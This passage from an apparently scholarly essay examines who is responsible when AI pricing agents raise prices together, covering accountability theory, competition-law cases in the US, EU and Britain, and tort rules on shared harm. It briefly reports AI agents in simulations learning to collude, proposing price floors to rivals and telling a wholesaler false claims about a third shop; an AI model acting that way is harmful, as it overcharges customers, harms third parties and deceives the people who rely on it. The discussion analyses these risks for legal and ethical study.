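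Two pricing systems that respond only to each other form a loop without a person in it, so the theorem does not apply to them. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that accountability is always possible in networks without mixed loops, however autonomous the agents are. Oddly, this means that an owner who checks the price every week and adjusts the system creates a mixed loop and may make accountability impossible, while an owner who never checks keeps it possible.

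A critic should first reject the second step of the proof. It implies that if compound autonomy were 1, nobody could give the outcome a probability above zero. But if nine in ten markets with such systems end up with high prices, anyone who knows that figure can put the probability at about 90 per cent without knowing anything about a particular system. The derivation in the appendix begins with a limit on foresight that includes how common the outcome is, but the limit used in the theorem leaves this out. Matthias made a similar mistake when he dismissed statistical foresight. Without the second step, high autonomy does not limit anyone's share, and the contradiction disappears.

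The first step is also doubtful for learned behaviour. In the model, the rules for how the agents respond to one another are fixed, so nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. A developer is outside the loop but trained the system, and different training could have produced different rules. If the model included the choice of training, attributability would no longer exclude the developer.

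Two of the axioms also face moral objections. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, which Kiener rejects. The foreseeability axiom limits people's shares by what they actually knew, so an owner could reduce their share by refusing to read warnings. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider several changes to the axioms and find that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They also argue that audits cannot restore accountability while autonomy stays above the threshold. But they accept that tools which reveal an agent's beliefs reduce its epistemic autonomy and may bring it below the threshold, so even on their account a developer has reason to find out what its system has learned.

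### When ignorance stops being an excuse

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that someone can be to blame for a harm they did not foresee if they could and should have known about it. In the pricing case, the mistake that came before the harm would be releasing a system, or switching it on, without testing it, but only if there was a reason to test at the time.

The reason to check for learned coordination has become stronger over the years. Before wider debate about collusion by pricing programs began around 2015, a developer could more easily say that it had no reason to look. By 2020, published simulations had given developers good reason to check. A small shop could perhaps still plead ignorance then, but that plea is much weaker now that the CMA has published a warning to businesses. These dates are rough and differ between parties, since a supermarket chain with economists on its staff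 should have known earlier than a family shop.

In variant (a), neither side has both systems, so neither can run the full forced-deviation test, but each can test its own system. The developer can make a copy of its system, show it a rival price that falls from 1.81 to 1.63, and see what it charges next. A system that matches the whole cut, or goes lower, is cutting its price by more than immediate profit would explain and needs a closer look. This test would miss two systems that keep prices high because neither tries a cut, but simulations against several different rivals might find them.

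Owners also have evidence in their own accounts. Suppose both shops charged 1.47 before they installed the systems. At 1.81, each shop earns 72 per cent more on every unit, while its sales fall by only about 14 per cent and its costs stay the same. The owner may think the software has simply found a better price, which is what it was bought to do. But if the shop across the road has raised its price by the same amount, a curious owner would wonder whether the two rises are connected, although the owner has a motive not to ask because the answer might cost money.

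A developer that ran sensible tests and got reassuring results has a good excuse if prices later rise, and so does an owner who asked for those results and monitored prices. In such cases, nobody may be to blame. This would resemble an ordinary accident and would not show that nobody can be responsible for what learning systems do.

### The developer and the deployer compared

| Variant | Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
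|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Separate systems | Developer | How its own system answers price cuts | The training, the default price cap, the warnings |
| (a) Separate systems | Deployer | That both shops' prices rose, and that experts warn about this | Its own price and instructions |
| (b) One developer's system | Developer | How two copies behave together, and which rivals use them | Both copies at once |
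| (b) One developer's system | Deployer | Perhaps that its rival uses the same system | Its own copy, or its choice of supplier |
| (c) Messages and a price floor | Developer | Whether its agents tend to propose price floors | The training, and limits on messages |
| (c) Messages and a price floor | Deployer | What its own agent wrote and received | The agent's access to the rival, and its instructions |

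In variant (a), the developers and owners have similar excuses, because none of them can see the whole pattern. Each developer is to blame, if at all, for selling a system it should have tested first, and each owner is to blame for ignoring signs that customers were paying too much. It would be unfair to blame either developer for failing to predict exactly how its system would behave with another that the developer had never seen.

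The developer is in a worse position in variant (b) because it has both systems, can test them together, and can check its customer list to see which rivals will use copies. It also sells to many shops, so it can learn from the first town where prices rise, while an owner sees only one town. The owner has a better excuse than the developer, unless the owner chose the system because the rival already had it.

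Developers can pass some of the responsibility on to owners, but only if they give owners what they need to act on it. A warning buried in the manual does little for a shopkeeper who can't tell whether a price of 1.81 is too high. A clear warning, a price cap that is on by default and an alert when both shops' prices rise together would help much more. An owner who then switched off the cap would be more to blame than the developer. The same may be true of an owner who changes the system's instructions after the developer has tested it, since a single added line made most of Tran and Yu's trained models abandon the price they had learned.

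In variant (c), the developer could find out before release whether its agents propose price floors to rivals, and reports from the vending-machine simulations give it good reason to check. Once the system is running, the owner may be the only one with access to the messages. The owner doesn't need to know economics to understand a message that asks a rival to charge at least a certain price. An owner who let an agent write to competitors and never read its messages would have a poor excuse, even if they had told the agent only to make a profit.

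## Agreement in competition law

An owner who never read the agent's messages may have a poor excuse, but a customer who sues under competition law usually still has to prove that the shops agreed on the price. In the United States, this requirement comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In a July ruling on hotel pricing software, Judge McKee (2026) called the section "deceptively simple". The two owners would break the law if they met and promised each other to charge 1.81, even if the price never held. They would not break it if they reached 1.81 just by watching each other, although their customers would pay the same.

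### Why US law permits tacit collusion

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi traces this difference to two practical problems. Courts cannot reliably tell tacit collusion from honest competition, and they have no good way to order firms to stop tacit collusion.

An agreement is hard to prove because prices can move together for innocent reasons. If the wholesale cost in the pricing case rose from 1.00 to about 1.39, two shops in ordinary competition would also charge 1.81, and an outsider who saw only the prices could not tell whether they were competing or coordinating. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors refused to supply new releases to a suburban cinema. Each had its own reason to refuse, because cinemas in the city centre drew bigger crowds. The US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself establish an agreement.

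Courts may be unable to tell from prices alone how firms reached them, even when the prices are plainly too high. In *American Tobacco* (1946), three companies that sold about 90 per cent of American cigarettes raised their list prices to $6.85 per thousand on the same day, while their costs were falling. The Supreme Court accepted that they had conspired. Critics think the evidence was barely enough, because three large sellers watching one another might have done the same without an agreement. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow calls this difficulty a paradox of proof, because having few sellers and visible prices makes an agreement easy to sustain but also less necessary. Courts therefore look for further evidence, known as plus factors, such as an exchange of private data or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

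The problem of remedy came up in *White v. R.M. Packer* (2011), about petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard that charged on average 56 cents a gallon more than stations on nearby Cape Cod. The stations asked whether they were supposed to "not post their prices", and the court accepted that they could not be expected to do that. Hiding prices would hurt drivers, who need to compare them. The alternative is for the court to set the price. In the pricing case, a judge could order both shops to charge 1.47, but in a real market nobody can look that figure up.

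In the 1960s, two American lawyers, Donald Turner and Richard Posner, disagreed about whether these problems should keep courts from applying the Sherman Act to tacit collusion. Neither thought that an agreement needs words. Posner compared tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement that offers $10 for the return of a lost dog. Anyone who brings the dog back can claim the money without having spoken to the owner. Posner argued that a firm that raises its price similarly makes an offer, which its rivals accept by raising theirs, and he proposed that courts apply the Act to such conduct.

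Turner agreed that people can express agreement through actions, but thought that a seller with few rivals behaves like any other sensible seller and only has to consider one more fact, how its rivals will react. If one of a hundred equal sellers doubles its sales at the others' expense, each rival loses about 1 per cent of its business. If one of three does so, each rival loses half and is bound to react. Turner thought no court could sensibly order a seller to ignore that reaction. The courts have mostly followed him. In 2015, Posner, by then an appeals judge, ruled for mobile phone companies whose text-message prices had risen together, because the evidence did not show an actual agreement.

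Courts have nonetheless found agreements without promises. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), an estate agent in the Washington area invited competitors to dinner and announced that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 per cent, whatever the others did. Several followed, and the court upheld their convictions. Because the host had disclaimed any commitment, the diners probably had no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. In the early 1990s, US airlines used a shared database to post fares before they took effect, with codes that rivals could interpret but passengers could not. If rivals did not match a planned rise, the airline postponed it. A settlement in 1994 ended the practice.

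Sethi calls these cases tacit agreements, which are illegal, to distinguish them from tacit collusion, which is legal. Each involves a practice that courts could forbid without hiding prices from customers or setting prices themselves. The debate about learning systems is largely over whether using one can be such a practice.

### Four ways in which software can coordinate prices

Lawyers usually divide the possible cases into four scenarios, which the competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke proposed.

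| Scenario | How coordination arises | Closest variant of the pricing case |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | None, unless the agents' messages in (c) count as their owners' |
| Hub and spoke | Rivals let the same outside software set or recommend their prices | (b) |
| Predictable Agent | Each firm programs its own software to respond to rivals by a fixed rule | None, since the owners wrote no such rule |
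| Digital Eye | Separate systems learn for themselves that coordination pays | (a) |

The Messenger scenario is legally easy. In 2015, David Topkins, who had used software to fix the prices of posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the first criminal prosecution for price fixing by algorithm. In a British case the following year, two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and set their software accordingly. According to Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), one of them wrote to the other when prices slipped, "Presume your software is broken". The software mattered little to the result because the sellers had agreed in the ordinary way.

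Variant (b) fits the hub-and-spoke scenario imperfectly. A hub normally knows what all its clients are doing and can set their prices to suit the group, whereas each copy in variant (b) works only for its own shop. If the copies learned to keep prices high, the case also partly fits the Digital Eye scenario. Variant (c) is harder to place because the systems learned to coordinate by themselves but then made their proposals in words, as human conspirators would.

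### Two hotel cases with different results

The closest American cases to variant (b) concern casino hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests complained that hotels in Las Vegas had all licensed Cendyn's GuestRev program. The program combined each hotel's confidential data with its rivals' public prices, and Cendyn said that hotels accepted the program's recommendations 90 per cent of the time. The trial court dismissed the case. It found nothing unreasonable in consulting public sources to set a price, and noted that the hotels had not committed to accepting the recommendations.

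On appeal, the guests argued that the contracts between Cendyn and each hotel were themselves unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in August 2025. It held that a software licence did not by itself restrain trade between a hotel and its rivals, and that competing hotels were engaging only in parallel conduct if each chose to buy the same software, even expecting the others to do so. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026, so the ruling stood.

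The second case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, concerns six hotels in Atlantic City. A trial court dismissed it in 2024, partly because the guests who sued had not claimed that the pricing software combined the hotels' confidential data. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reversed the dismissal. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the appeals court read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data along with similar data from its competitors. According to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026), the court accepted that a hotel may have independent business reasons to use pricing software, but faulted the trial court for giving too little weight to the "complexity and novelty" of such software.

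Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit's ruling was the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of price fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss. The case now returns to the trial court, where the guests still have to prove their allegations that the hotels fixed prices. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible conflict with *Gibson* that could lead the Supreme Court to take up the question after all. But the two decisions may be compatible, because the complaints described the software differently. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the pooling of confidential data as the important variable.

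If that is right, neither ruling helps the customers in variant (b). The shops share a developer, but no confidential data passes between them, which makes their case more like *Gibson*. The customers would need further evidence, for example that the developer had told each shop that its rival used the same system and that both would earn more if they left the system's prices alone. The Supreme Court treated a similar invitation as enough in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A cinema chain had sent film distributors a letter that listed all the recipients and demanded higher admission prices at rival cinemas. Each distributor complied knowing that the others had received the same proposal.

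### RealPage and Amazon

The RealPage cases concern a more active hub. RealPage supplies American landlords with software that recommends rents. One of its products drew on private data about more than eleven million homes, including lease terms and future vacancies. The US Department of Justice alleged that landlords usually accepted a rent within 5 per cent of the recommendation, and that RealPage's advisers pressed landlords who wanted to deviate from it. One executive said that as more landlords joined, it became easier for them to move "in unison versus against each other".

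In December 2023, a federal court in Tennessee allowed renters' claims against RealPage and landlords to go ahead. The judge found it most persuasive that each landlord had supplied private data knowing that competitors would do the same, and that RealPage would use the pooled data to advise them all. But he declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, the way courts treat an ordinary cartel, so the renters would have to show that it harmed competition. The class action has since moved into settlement talks. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the judge refused to let a group of state attorneys general join the talks, but said he would consider their objections to any settlement.

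The Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage mainly restricts the use of competitors' private data. Greystar, a large landlord, separately agreed to pay $7 million to settle with several states. Sethi thinks the data restrictions don't address the problem, because a program can find the most profitable joint price without using competitors' private data. It can recommend a small increase to all its clients at once, check each client's own profits, and repeat until profits stop rising. No client's private data has to influence what another client is told. Two learners that test high prices in the same week can also discover by accident that raising prices together is profitable.

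*FTC v. Amazon* comes closest to the Predictable Agent scenario. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to predict which rival shops would follow a price rise, raised the prices they were likely to match, and reversed the increase if they did not. According to the FTC, this earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and Amazon switched the program off at times when regulators were paying close attention.

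In September 2024, the court let the claim proceed as a complaint about Amazon's own conduct, not about an agreement. The FTC could bring it because the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", which include some things that one firm does alone. An earlier appeals ruling, *Ethyl* (1984), requires evidence beyond parallel prices in such cases, for example of an intention to harm competition. The FTC has alleged that intention against Amazon, but the court does not appear to have decided yet whether Nessie was illegal. In variant (a), the owners asked only for profit and did not know that their systems were coordinating, so this kind of claim would probably fail too.

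### Concerted practices in Europe and Britain

European law is broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Businesses must decide independently how to act on the market, without direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's behaviour. Such contact can amount to a concerted practice even if nobody promises anything.

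The leading case on software is *Eturas* (2016), about a Lithuanian website through which travel agencies sold holidays. The website's operator sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the booking software. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agencies could be liable even though they had not discussed the cap with one another. According to Goodwin, an authority has to show that the firms knew of the common system, tacitly assented to it, and did not publicly distance themselves from it. A firm can defend itself by showing that it objected or consistently gave discounts above the cap.

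In variant (b), a similar message from the developer could make both owners liable if they read it and carried on. Without such a message, they have nothing to assent to. The developer could also be liable, because the Court held in *AC-Treuhand* (2015) that a consultancy which helped to organise a cartel had broken Article 101, even though it did not sell the cartel's products. But the consultancy had actively contributed by arranging meetings and monitoring the members, which is much more than selling a system that later learns to keep prices high.

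Variant (c) is a stronger case in Europe than in the table of scenarios, because the two businesses' agents were in direct contact about prices. An authority would still have to connect the messages to the owners. It could argue that an owner who lets an agent write to competitors is responsible for what it writes, as an employer is for an employee. In 2018 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, similarly warned businesses that they would be responsible for what their automated systems did. None of the European cases described here tested that view on agents that made proposals nobody had asked for.

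Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds that existing cases cover the first three scenarios but not the Digital Eye. No EU or national authority had punished separate systems for learning to collude, and Brambilla identifies four open questions. The first is whether Article 101 applies at all, since it does not prohibit ordinary tacit collusion. If it does apply, the others are whether the conduct is an agreement or a concerted practice, whether authorities could condemn it without proving its effects, and who would be liable. Brambilla proposes reading the article in light of its purpose, so that it can cover such systems. That would protect customers in variant (a), but it would also drop the requirement of contact between firms, which has so far distinguished a concerted practice from two firms watching each other. In a European Commission inquiry published in 2017, 53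 per cent of the retailers who responded tracked competitors' online prices, and two thirds of those used software to do it.

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a prohibition much like Article 101, and in March 2026 the CMA confirmed that it applies to pricing programs only if there is an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without establishing that the firms reached any understanding. This power suits variant (a) better than a search for an agreement does, since the CMA could act on the 1.81 without accusing either owner of anything. However, a market investigation is meant to make the market work better and does not return the 34,000 a month to customers.

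The authority is also pursuing more conventional cases. In February 2026, it opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a hotel data tool. A business that breaks the prohibition can be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

### New laws in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws about pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a methodology used by two or more persons that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price" or other commercial term. The definition does not distinguish between public and private data, so the system in variant (b) seems to qualify even though it uses only posted prices.

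A system that fits the definition is not necessarily illegal. The law forbids people to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade, so it still matters whether there was an agreement. It also forbids them to coerce someone else into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, but nobody has coerced the owners in variant (b). AB 325 makes it easier to start a case under California's competition law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Variant (a) falls outside the definition because the shops have separate systems.

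New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing, so it does not apply to the two shops, but it would matter for landlords in their position. It forbids landlords to set rents, knowingly or recklessly, on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. RealPage has challenged the law in court, arguing among other things that it could apply to a landlord who sets rents in Microsoft Excel. If the law is that broad, it might also cover a landlord's own learning system that takes in rivals' rents. But the phrase "coordinating function" suggests an intermediary between landlords, and a court could well read it that way.

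### Sethi's argument for a tacit agreement

Sethi argues that no new law is necessary, because learning systems remove both reasons for tolerating tacit collusion. Experts can read or test a program to find out why a price is high, whereas they cannot examine a manager's thoughts. A court can also order a firm to change its program without setting the firm's prices or making it hide them from customers. Using a program that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones is therefore an avoidable practice, like the dinner announcement or the airlines' coded fares, and can count as a tacit agreement. Sethi adds that software makes collusion faster and more stable, which makes tolerating it more harmful.

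Each scenario gets its own test and remedy.

| Scenario | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable Agent | Experts read the code to see whether the price depends on rivals' behaviour | Switch off or delete the program |
| Digital Eye | Experts run a copy in a simulated market and force a price cut | Limit the system's memory of rivals' prices, or penalise collusion in training |
| Hub and spoke | Economists check whether clients' prices rise as more rivals adopt the software | End the clients' contracts with the supplier |

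Sethi proposes that courts apply these tests in a shortened version of the rule of reason, under which a judge weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Under the full version, by one count that Sethi cites, 97 per cent of cases fail at the first step, where the plaintiff has to show harm.

For variant (a), the proposal has a practical advantage over testing by developers, because a court could order both owners to produce their systems and have an expert run the forced-deviation test on the actual pair.

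The results may be less clear than Sethi expects. Sethi treats any rule that ties a shop's price to its rival's as a sign of collusion, on the grounds that competitive firms take the market price as given. But this assumption fits a market with very many sellers, not one with two shops. Even a shop that cares only about this month's profit partly follows a rival's price cut, so experts would need to show a stronger response than that, and they might not be able to tell from the code how strong the response is.

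A system might also not fit the pattern of reward and punishment. If it responded even to a price *rise* with a cut, as many Q-learning programs did, a defence expert could reasonably say that a program which punishes cooperation is not enforcing an agreement. If the two systems charge 1.81 only because neither has learned to try a cut, they will pass the test and the customers will have no claim.

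Sethi's remedy for learning systems also has a gap. It would stop them from storing rivals' past prices but let them respond to current or recent ones. The Q-learning programs in the experiments remember only the last period's prices, which is enough to make a price cut unprofitable. A stricter limit would probably help, since Keppo and colleagues found a much smaller rise in prices when one of two agents could not see its rival's past prices. But shops would then find it harder to notice that a competitor has lowered its prices.

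The economist Joseph Harrington proposed the test for shared software. If a supplier coordinates its clients, their prices should rise as more of their rivals join, whereas the number of rivals who join should make no difference if it advises each client independently. The developer in variant (b) sells in many towns, so an economist could compare prices in towns where one of two shops uses the system with prices in towns where both do, after allowing for differences in costs and demand. The German petrol stations in small markets showed the pattern expected from coordination.

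Sethi's claim that only coordination can produce such a pattern seems too strong. Suppose both shops used to charge 1.37 out of habit, which was less than their best price. If one adopts a system that finds its own best price, it will charge about 1.43, because its rival still charges 1.37. If both adopt the system, they will charge 1.47. The clients' price therefore rises with adoption even though each copy competes as hard as it can. This increase is small compared with a jump to 1.81, so the test can still be useful, but a court would have to consider the size of the effect as well as its direction.

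### Whether an agreement needs human minds

The main objection to Sethi's argument is that an agreement requires a meeting of minds, and learning systems either have no minds or have minds that have not met. Michal Gal, a competition scholar, holds that an algorithm cannot have the intention an agreement requires, but that its programmer or user can supply it. Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein think that two chief executives could be treated as agreeing if both actively choose pricing algorithms "with predictable consequences". On this view, the two owners in variant (b), who each relied on the other's software, might have an agreement, but the unsuspecting owners in variant (a) would not.

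Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" wherever it appears. If two shops could each lawfully employ a Bob who watched the other's prices, it is hard to see why software should be treated differently. Sethi replies that a court can examine and change software in ways that it could not examine and change Bob. That answers the practical worry, but someone who thinks an agreement needs minds will say that a program's behaviour does not become an agreement just because the program is easy to examine.

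Sethi replies, more fundamentally, that American competition law has never used the word "agreement" in its ordinary sense. Firms often admit that they intend to follow each other's prices, which is legal. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary, however explicitly the two agree, because they were never independent competitors. Sethi concludes that courts care about economic effects, and that intention matters only as evidence of them.

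*Copperweld* shows that an ordinary agreement may not be enough in law, but not that the law can do without one. Where courts have found an agreement without promises, the parties at least knew what their competitors were doing and could respond. The estate agents heard the announcement, and the film distributors could see one another's names on the letter. The owners in variant (a) have no such knowledge, so applying Section 1 to them would go further than any of these precedents.

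It would also be costly for the owners. Customers who win a price-fixing case in the United States can recover three times their loss, which would be 102,000 for each month of the overcharge. Sethi defends such liability as a way to make firms test their systems, just as liability for employees makes them train their staff. Deterrence may be a good reason to make owners pay something. But if a court called the price of 1.81 a tacit agreement on this basis, the owners would be liable without having shared any intention, and customers could not tell from the word "agreement" whether the owners were to blame.

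### Banning properties of pricing programs

Harrington has also proposed that the law forbid pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. An expert could look for a forbidden property in the code, or enter different prices and see how the program responds. Harrington expects such a ban to do little damage to honest competition, because the properties that help programs collude seem distinct from those that make them efficient. Sethi borrows much of this reasoning but uses it to prove an agreement, which a direct ban would not require.

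A ban fits variant (a) better, since each owner would be responsible only for their own shop's system. It could also cover one-sided enforcement, where one system punishes price cuts and the other does not respond to anything. Calling that an agreement would be strange, but a regulator could still forbid the punishing system. Owners could also check whether their system complied before switching it on, without knowing what the rival used.

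Choosing which properties to forbid is difficult. A rule against matching a competitor's price cut in full would prohibit many systems that enforce high prices, but it would also prohibit a shop's promise never to be undersold, which customers might want to keep. Some properties also arise only from the combination of two programs. If two programs keep prices high only when paired with each other, as Q-learning programs tend to, a regulator who examined each separately might find nothing to forbid in either. Testing the pair would solve this, but then an owner who had been complying with the law could start breaking it because a competitor changed its software.

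## Liability for a shared harm without agreement

Customers who cannot prove an agreement might try tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Courts have long used it to make several people pay for one harm, even when they had no agreement. But each of them must have done something wrong or supplied something defective, and charging a high price usually doesn't count as either.

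### Acting in concert

Concerted action is the tort rule that comes closest to requiring an agreement. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, makes people liable for harm someone else did if they acted wrongfully with that person under a common design. They are also liable if they knew the other person was breaching a duty and gave substantial help or encouragement, or if they gave substantial help while breaching a duty of their own. A tacit understanding is enough for a common design. Courts have used the rule to hold both drivers in a race liable when only one of them injured somebody.

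The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) discusses an earlier case, *Orser v. George*, in which three hunters fired at a water bird in the direction of a man who was killed. Two of them took turns with the gun that fired the fatal bullet. The third used a different gun, but an appeal court let the claim against him proceed because he might have known that the others were endangering the man and might have encouraged them by joining in.

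*Sindell* also shows a limit of the rule. Judith Sindell blamed her malignant tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. She argued that the drug's makers had acted in concert because they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The court rejected this argument because companies in many industries do the same. If imitation counted as concerted action, almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its whole industry.

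The owners in variants (a) and (b) have even less in common than the drug companies, which knew whose tests they were relying on. Systems that enforce a price do more than imitate each other, but an owner who knows nothing about the enforcement has no understanding with anyone. The messages in variant (c) do contain a common design, but a customer would still have to show that the design was the owners' and that carrying it out was a tort.

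### One injury from separate wrongs

C. H. Landers owned a small lake in Texas, which he had cleaned and stocked with fish. Around 1 April 1949, a disposal company's salt-water pipeline broke near his land, and so did an oil company's pipeline. Landers said that both leaks reached the lake and killed the fish, which he valued at $126.15 or more. Texas courts then held each company liable only for the damage it had caused itself. Landers could not prove how much damage either company had caused, so he stood to recover nothing.

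The Texas Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952). If several people's wrongful acts combine to produce an injury that nobody can divide among them with reasonable certainty, each is liable for all of it. The injured person can sue one or all of them, and anyone sued can bring in the others. This is joint and several liability without any common plan. However, the oil company was not liable for the trees and grass Landers lost to salt water flowing from the disposal company's pipe to the lake.

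The Sixth Circuit's *Michie v. Great Lakes Steel Division* (1974) applied the same reasoning to air pollution. Thirty-seven people in Ontario sued three companies that ran seven plants across the river in the United States. They claimed that the fumes had mixed in the air before reaching their homes, but not that the companies had worked together. The court allowed the claim to continue, holding that Michigan law left the wrongdoers to divide the damages among themselves and that a company that paid the full amount could seek contributions from the others.

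An older Michigan case shows why the court preferred this rule. A car struck a pedestrian and threw him in front of a streetcar, which struck him again. His widow lost her case because she could not prove which impact had killed him. The newer rule would have helped her. But if the evidence allows a jury to separate the injuries with reasonable certainty, the jury must do so, even if it is difficult.

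The courts in *Landers* and *Michie* ruled before trial, so neither found that the companies had done the damage. Many American states have since limited joint and several liability by statute, so a court today might order a smaller payment.

### When nobody knows who did it

According to the victims, the leaks and the fumes all contributed to the harm. But in the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), only one of two people could have caused the main injury. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men, who both fired at a bird in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet lodged in his eye and another in his lip. Nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet in his eye.

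The court made both hunters liable for the whole loss because neither had proved that the other was responsible. Both had been careless, and together they had left Summers unable to identify which of them hit him. The court thought judges in similar cases had strained the idea of acting in concert by applying it to hunters. It considered it fairer to say openly that each careless hunter had to prove, if he could, that he had not caused the injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

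Sindell could not use this rule, because about 200 companies had made DES and her appeal involved only five, none of which might have made the pills her mother took. The court therefore created market-share liability. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it shows that it could not have made the pills that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

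Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's illness. The majority answered that each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its own DES had caused. This reasoning works over many lawsuits, but it does not show that the company that caused the harm paid in any one of them.

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California later confirmed that each company owes only its own share. If the companies in court made 90 per cent of the drug, the claimant recovers 90 per cent of the damages. The claimants had suggested scaling up the shares to cover the missing tenth, so that a company with 9 per cent of the market would pay 10 per cent. The court refused, because the company would then be paying for other companies' pills.

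Sindell had also relied on *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a case about 13 children injured by blasting caps in 12 separate explosions. The six defendants made nearly all the blasting caps in the United States and had left part of their safety work to a trade association. The court in *Hall* thought they might therefore have controlled the risk jointly, but warned against applying this reasoning to an industry with countless small producers. The Supreme Court of California declined to extend it to 200 drug makers whose testing and warnings the government largely controlled. A handful of AI developers that left their safety testing to a shared body would look more like the blasting-cap makers.

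| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What each defendant owes |
|---|---|---|
| Concerted action | A wrong, and that the defendant joined a common design to commit it or knowingly helped | The whole loss |
| Indivisible injury | That each defendant did wrong and contributed to a harm nobody can reasonably divide | The whole loss |
| Alternative liability | That every defendant did wrong and one of them caused the harm | The whole loss, unless it proves that it was not the cause |
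| Market-share liability | That the defendants wrongfully sold the same harmful product, and that together they had a substantial share of sales | Its share of sales, unless it proves that it did not make the item |

### A fire above two shops

Physical harm is the easiest example for seeing how these rules would apply to AI agents. Suppose the two shops share a building and a power cable, and each has an agent that runs its freezers and tries to keep the electricity bill low. Both agents learn to do most of the cooling in the cheapest hour of the night. The cable can carry either shop's load but not both, and one night it overheats and starts a fire that does 100,000 of damage to the flat upstairs.

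If both owners carelessly switched off a limit on how much power their freezers could draw, the tenant is in much the same position as Landers. Nobody can say which half of the electricity burned the flat, so the tenant can claim the full 100,000 from either owner. The tenant does not have to show that the agents were coordinating or intended anything. But if only one owner switched off the limit, the other did nothing wrong and owes nothing, even though both shops' freezers overloaded the cable.

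*Summers* would matter if a single overheated freezer had started the fire and investigators could not tell whose it was. The tenant would have to show that both owners had been careless and that the fire must have started in one of their freezers. If a third shop had a freezer in the room, the tenant would also have to sue its owner and show that this owner had been careless too.

Market-share liability is harder to apply here because AI systems differ from each other and behave differently under different instructions, whereas all the DES makers used one formula. The closest case might be several firms selling the same openly available model under their own names. If the fire destroyed every record of which firm had supplied the shop, the tenant could argue that the copies were as interchangeable as the DES pills.

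Agents could also cause a shared financial loss. Suppose both shops' agents falsely tell a wholesaler that a third shop is about to go bankrupt, and the wholesaler stops supplying it. False claims were common enough among the vending-machine agents to make this plausible. The third shop could argue that its lost profit is a single injury that nobody can divide between the two messages. It would still need to show that each message was a wrong for which the shop whose agent sent it is liable. Courts are generally less willing to compensate people for financial loss caused by carelessness than for physical damage such as a burnt flat, so much could depend on whether the owners knew what their agents were writing.

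### What each shop would owe

Suppose a court found that both shops in the pricing case had wronged their customers. The first shop made 60 per cent of the sales and the second 40 per cent, so their shares of the monthly overcharge are 20,400 and 13,600. The table is based on the assumption that the shops settle up with each other in the same proportions.

| Who can pay | Joint and several liability | Liability by shares |
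|---|---|---|
| Both shops | Customers can collect 34,000 from either, and the shops end up bearing 20,400 and 13,600 | The shops pay 20,400 and 13,600 |
| Only the first | It pays 34,000 | It pays 20,400, and customers lose 13,600 |
| Only the second | It pays 34,000 | It pays 13,600, and customers lose 20,400 |

If both shops are solvent and the customers sue both, everyone ends up bearing the same amount under either rule. If one shop has gone bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the surviving shop cover the bankrupt shop's share as well as its own. If the smaller shop is the survivor, it pays two and a half times its own share. Under liability by shares, the customers bear the loss of the bankrupt shop's share.

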